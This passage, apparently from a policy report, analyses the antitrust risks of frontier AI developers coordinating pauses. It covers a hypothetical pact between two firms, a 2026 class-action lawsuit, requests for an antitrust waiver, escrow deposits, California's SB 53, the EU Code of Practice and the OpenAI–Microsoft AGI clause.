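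A and B could still lose under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A and B would therefore need to show a benefit to competition itself, perhaps that customers can't judge safety and would buy more from developers that outsiders had checked. Felstead sees some merit in a different argument, that a court might be more lenient because catastrophic risks fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction.

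Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses. Suppose 50 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that a year-long slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less. Their losses would be $600 million, and the damages would be $1.8 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal agencies decide. According to Just Security, employees of some leading developers often name company lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason that companies don't collaborate more on safety.

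### Four ways to set up the promise

Felstead applied this law to the four versions of coordinated pausing described earlier. His main finding, which is awkward for A and B, is that commitment, notification, verification and penalties all make a pause more effective but also help to prove that an agreement exists.

| Design | Have A and B made an agreement? | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| A promises alone | No, unless the promise is really an offer to B | Harmless legally, but a fully secret promise can't influence B |
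| Each signs with the same auditor | Perhaps, and more likely if one company's score stops both | Hiding the levels helps; hiding the contracts looks bad |
| A and B sign a private pact | Yes | Makes the pact look like a cartel |
| A statute requires the pause | No, they are obeying the law | Little effect |

The first design leaves A free to hire an auditor and have the auditor publish its agreed sentences, so that B reads them along with everyone else. A can also take rivals into account without making a deal with them, as Anthropic does in its current policy, under which it may delay depending on what its competitors have built. The risk grows when A asks for something in return.

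If companies A and B share an auditor but each promises to stop only when its own score reaches its own level, they have made two separate promises. Felstead warns that if A's score also requires B to stop, the contracts would work like a joint limit on output, although objective tests and an independent auditor would strengthen the case for a full review.

Signing separate documents gives companies little protection from antitrust law if each signs only because the other does. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC ruling against Toys "R" Us, which had made separate deals with toy makers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs. The toy makers had wanted assurances that their competitors would do the same, which helped the FTC show that they had agreed with one another.

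The private pact would suit B best if it were lawful, because B could then sue A for breaking it. But courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so B might have no enforceable contract. The executives who signed could also face prosecution. The Sherman Act allows prison sentences of up to ten years, though prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for clear cases such as price-fixing.

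A law requiring developers to pause would largely remove the antitrust problem. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. No federal law yet requires them to do so. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, reports that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, testing before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

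### Which secrets help and which hurt

Competition agencies worry about rivals sharing their plans, so it helps if A hides its 180 from B. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, proposes three tests for whether an exchange of information should be presumed lawful: the information should be routine rather than strategic, old rather than current, and combined so that it does not identify any one company.

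The auditor's regular message to B, that none of A's models has reached A's level, fails all three. ITIF wants the agencies to restore a safe harbour written for health care in 1996, which required a third party to collect the information, at least five companies to contribute, and the data to be more than three months old. A joint statement from five developers could meet those conditions, but B could read it only well after a six-week pause had ended.

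Hiding the whole arrangement from customers and the government is much riskier. A jury could take the secrecy as a sign that A and B knew they were doing wrong. Plaintiffs normally have four years to sue, but deliberate concealment can pause that period and leave A and B exposed to a lawsuit for longer. A and B should therefore disclose everything to the government, while still hiding their numbers from each other.

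A law from 1984, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, already allows something like this for joint research. Companies notify the two federal agencies, which publish the names of the parties and the general purpose of the venture but keep the details confidential. In return, courts review the venture case by case, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. That limit would reduce the $1.8 billion above to $600 million.

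A and B might be able to register a joint project to develop their capability index. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending the law to allow pauses that have specific safety triggers, a time limit and outside review.

The companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they sign. The department can say that it doesn't currently intend to sue, say that it might, or decline to state its intentions. It normally publishes the request and its reply, but applicants can ask it to withhold sensitive details. A favourable letter would be useful evidence of good faith, though it wouldn't bind states or private plaintiffs.

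### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded publicly the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

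The plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually or asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This weakens one part of their evidence, the July petition by AI company employees, because the petition asked the government to support an international effort. The Supreme Court has long protected lobbying from antitrust claims, even when competitors lobby together.

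The replies of 12 September are better evidence, since a public proposal followed by same-day support looks a little like the letters in *Interstate Circuit*. However, supporting an idea is different from promising to carry it out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying the company needn't wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs could call this an acceptance of Amodei's plan, while OpenAI could say he meant safety work in general. The later slowdowns also have other explanations, as OpenAI paused after its September security incident and Anthropic presented its delay as its own decision.

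The case was eleven weeks old in early December. If the companies ask the court to dismiss it, the plaintiffs will have to show that their complaint describes more than the parallel behaviour in *Twombly*. Their evidence is mostly public statements. A secret contract between A and B, if discovered, would be much easier to use in court than those statements.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government didn't need to take part in talks between companies but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

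Officials were sceptical of the request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was sufficient but offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law didn't prohibit it. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

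Mondaq cites a 2014 federal policy under which companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats. This is a good model for warning a rival about a dangerous flaw, but it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, as A and B would.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies, such as prompt business review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition, because *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) may forbid it and because agencies might then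 weigh other social goals against competition too. At least one was open to an exemption.

In early December the companies still had no waiver, though the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. The department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into whether to replace them. Until the agencies replace them, a business review letter is probably the best protection available to A and B, but it would still leave them open to a lawsuit like the one in September.

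### Who can act on a broken promise

Consumer-protection law mostly punishes companies for misleading people, so a partly secret promise is easier to enforce than a wholly secret one. A makes a false statement of fact if it announces a secret pausing level that doesn't exist, but it can break a promise it never mentioned without misleading any customer. A could publish "We will stop training at a level no higher than 210, and an auditor holds the exact figure", which would give a regulator something definite to check.

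The regulator would also need to see the evidence. The FTC has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel documents and testimony from executives. The FTC could use such powers to learn A's hidden level. The White House Accord has no enforcement mechanism of its own, but the FTC might be able to act against a company that falsely claimed to follow it, because the company could be deceiving its customers.

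Customers can also sue over misleading advertising. In November a judge let part of a case proceed over how Anthropic had advertised the usage included in its top Claude plans, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading" (Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*). Safety promises are often too vague to support such a case. A court can check how much usage a customer received, but it would struggle to decide whether a company had taken safety "seriously".

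If A breaks a contract with B, B can claim damages for its losses. In the first payoff table, A gained 2 by racing while B slowed, and B lost 8. If A had to pay B 8 whenever it was caught, cheating would not be worthwhile if the chance of getting caught were above 25%. But in a real case, B would have to prove what it would have earned during a joint pause that never happened. If A's only contract is with the auditor, B may not be able to sue, and the auditor has lost almost nothing.

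Company directors are another possible enforcer. Shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore a serious risk to the company, but such cases are hard to win, and shareholders are unlikely to sue over a rule they have never heard of. The directors also owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to B. A board that adopts the 180 can generally repeal it the next day. The board could make repeal harder by putting the rule in the company's charter, which shareholders would have to vote to change, but charters are public documents, so this would disclose the rule.

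A regulator's order is stronger. The FTC often settles a deception case with an order that sets rules for the company's conduct, and fines the company if it breaks them. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. A regulator could keep the 180 in a confidential annex. But the FTC normally issues such orders only after accusing a company of wrongdoing.

### How large a deposit has to be

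A deposit held in escrow, meaning by a neutral third party, avoids the need to prove losses. Suppose A would gain 100 by breaking its promise, has a 50% chance of getting caught, and would keep the gain either way. If it forfeits a deposit *D* when caught, its average profit from cheating is

100 − 0.5 × *D*

The deposit therefore has to be more than 200. If A also lost the gain when caught, perhaps because it had to delete the new model, it would get 100 half the time and lose *D* the other half. A deposit of just over 100 would then be enough.

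The table also shows the result for detection chances of 95% and 26%, which 300 checks gave when 1% and 0.1% of A's computing records were forbidden, respectively.

| Chance of getting caught | Minimum deposit if A keeps the gain | Minimum deposit if A loses the gain when caught |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 105 | 5 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 26% | 385 | 285 |

Better detection and a rule that takes away the gain can thus greatly reduce the deposit needed, which matters because deposits are costly even for an honest company. If 100 stands for $1 billion, A must deposit $2 billion. If the escrow account pays 4% interest and A could earn 10% elsewhere, the deposit costs A $120 million a year. A 2% chance that the arbitrator wrongly finds a breach costs it another $40 million on average.

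The contract also has to specify who gets a forfeited deposit. If B gets it, B has a $2 billion incentive to accuse A falsely. Giving it to a safety research fund that neither company controls would remove this incentive, though it would leave B without compensation.

American courts also generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they reject sums meant to punish, so a deposit designed to be twice what A could gain may not be enforceable. English courts have been more flexible since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), when the UK Supreme Court asked whether the sum was out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. The parties might therefore prefer a contract under English law. That would not help if the promise itself was an illegal agreement between A and B, so the safest deposit is one that backs a promise A makes alone.

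### Filing safety information in confidence

Two sets of rules already let developers give regulators safety information that the public does not see. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
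| What developers publish | Their safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What they may withhold | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken their safeguards |
| Who sees the rest | The state's Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use; the company keeps the passages it removed | The EU's AI Office gets the full framework and reports, except where national security law forbids it |
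| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must follow the framework they publish, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they remove information from the published version, they must describe the kind of information and why they removed it, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. The incident reports and risk summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from state public-records law.

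A could use these rules to make its secret level legally enforceable by including the pausing rule in its framework as a threshold for catastrophic risk and blacking out the number as a trade secret. If A then trained past 180, it would break its own framework, and California's attorney general could demand the unredacted version and sue. A would also have to publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and give a reason, so it could not quietly raise its level to 190. No company is publicly known to have used the law this way, and a court might not accept that a single number is a trade secret.

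However, SB 53's $1 million penalty is far too small to deter a frontier developer. With a 50% chance of detection, it offsets a gain of only $500,000. Under the EU rules, a company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion, which at the same odds would offset a gain of $750 million. SB 53's duties to report on each frontier model also depend on how much computing the model used. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so these duties might not cover them.

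The EU's AI Office learns more than California does. The Code requires companies to define levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached so far. B would want to see A's estimate, but the AI Act requires officials to keep such information confidential. Like A's auditor, the AI Office sees information that B cannot, but it has no duty to tell B whether A is keeping its promise.

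More states are following California. According to Tam, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. An Illinois auditor might be able to check a redacted threshold every year, rather than only after a scandal.

### The OpenAI and Microsoft "AGI clause"

A valuable contract between OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, has already relied on a secret threshold. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's most advanced technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter publicly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its board was supposed to decide when the company had reached it.

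In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, based on documents it had obtained, that the companies had agreed in 2023 to another contractual definition of AGI: a system that could generate about $100 billion in profits. That amount was the maximum that OpenAI's early investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. Wired later reported that OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement that it had met this profit test.

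Because the contract's definition was secret, people who knew only the charter would have expected the clause to depend on AI's capabilities, when it depended largely on profit. A highly capable system that OpenAI gave away might meet the charter's definition but not the contract's. The profit test was also less precise than it looked, because a system's ability to generate $100 billion has to be forecast, and two companies with opposite interests could dispute the forecast for years.

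In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would therefore no longer judge its own claim, but the companies did not publish the panel's members or the definition of AGI it would use. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models developed after AGI.

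OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence to the models and products until 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive. A declaration of AGI would therefore no longer end the payments or the licence. The companies had negotiated for years over an AGI threshold that few people had seen, and they have now largely replaced it with fixed dates.
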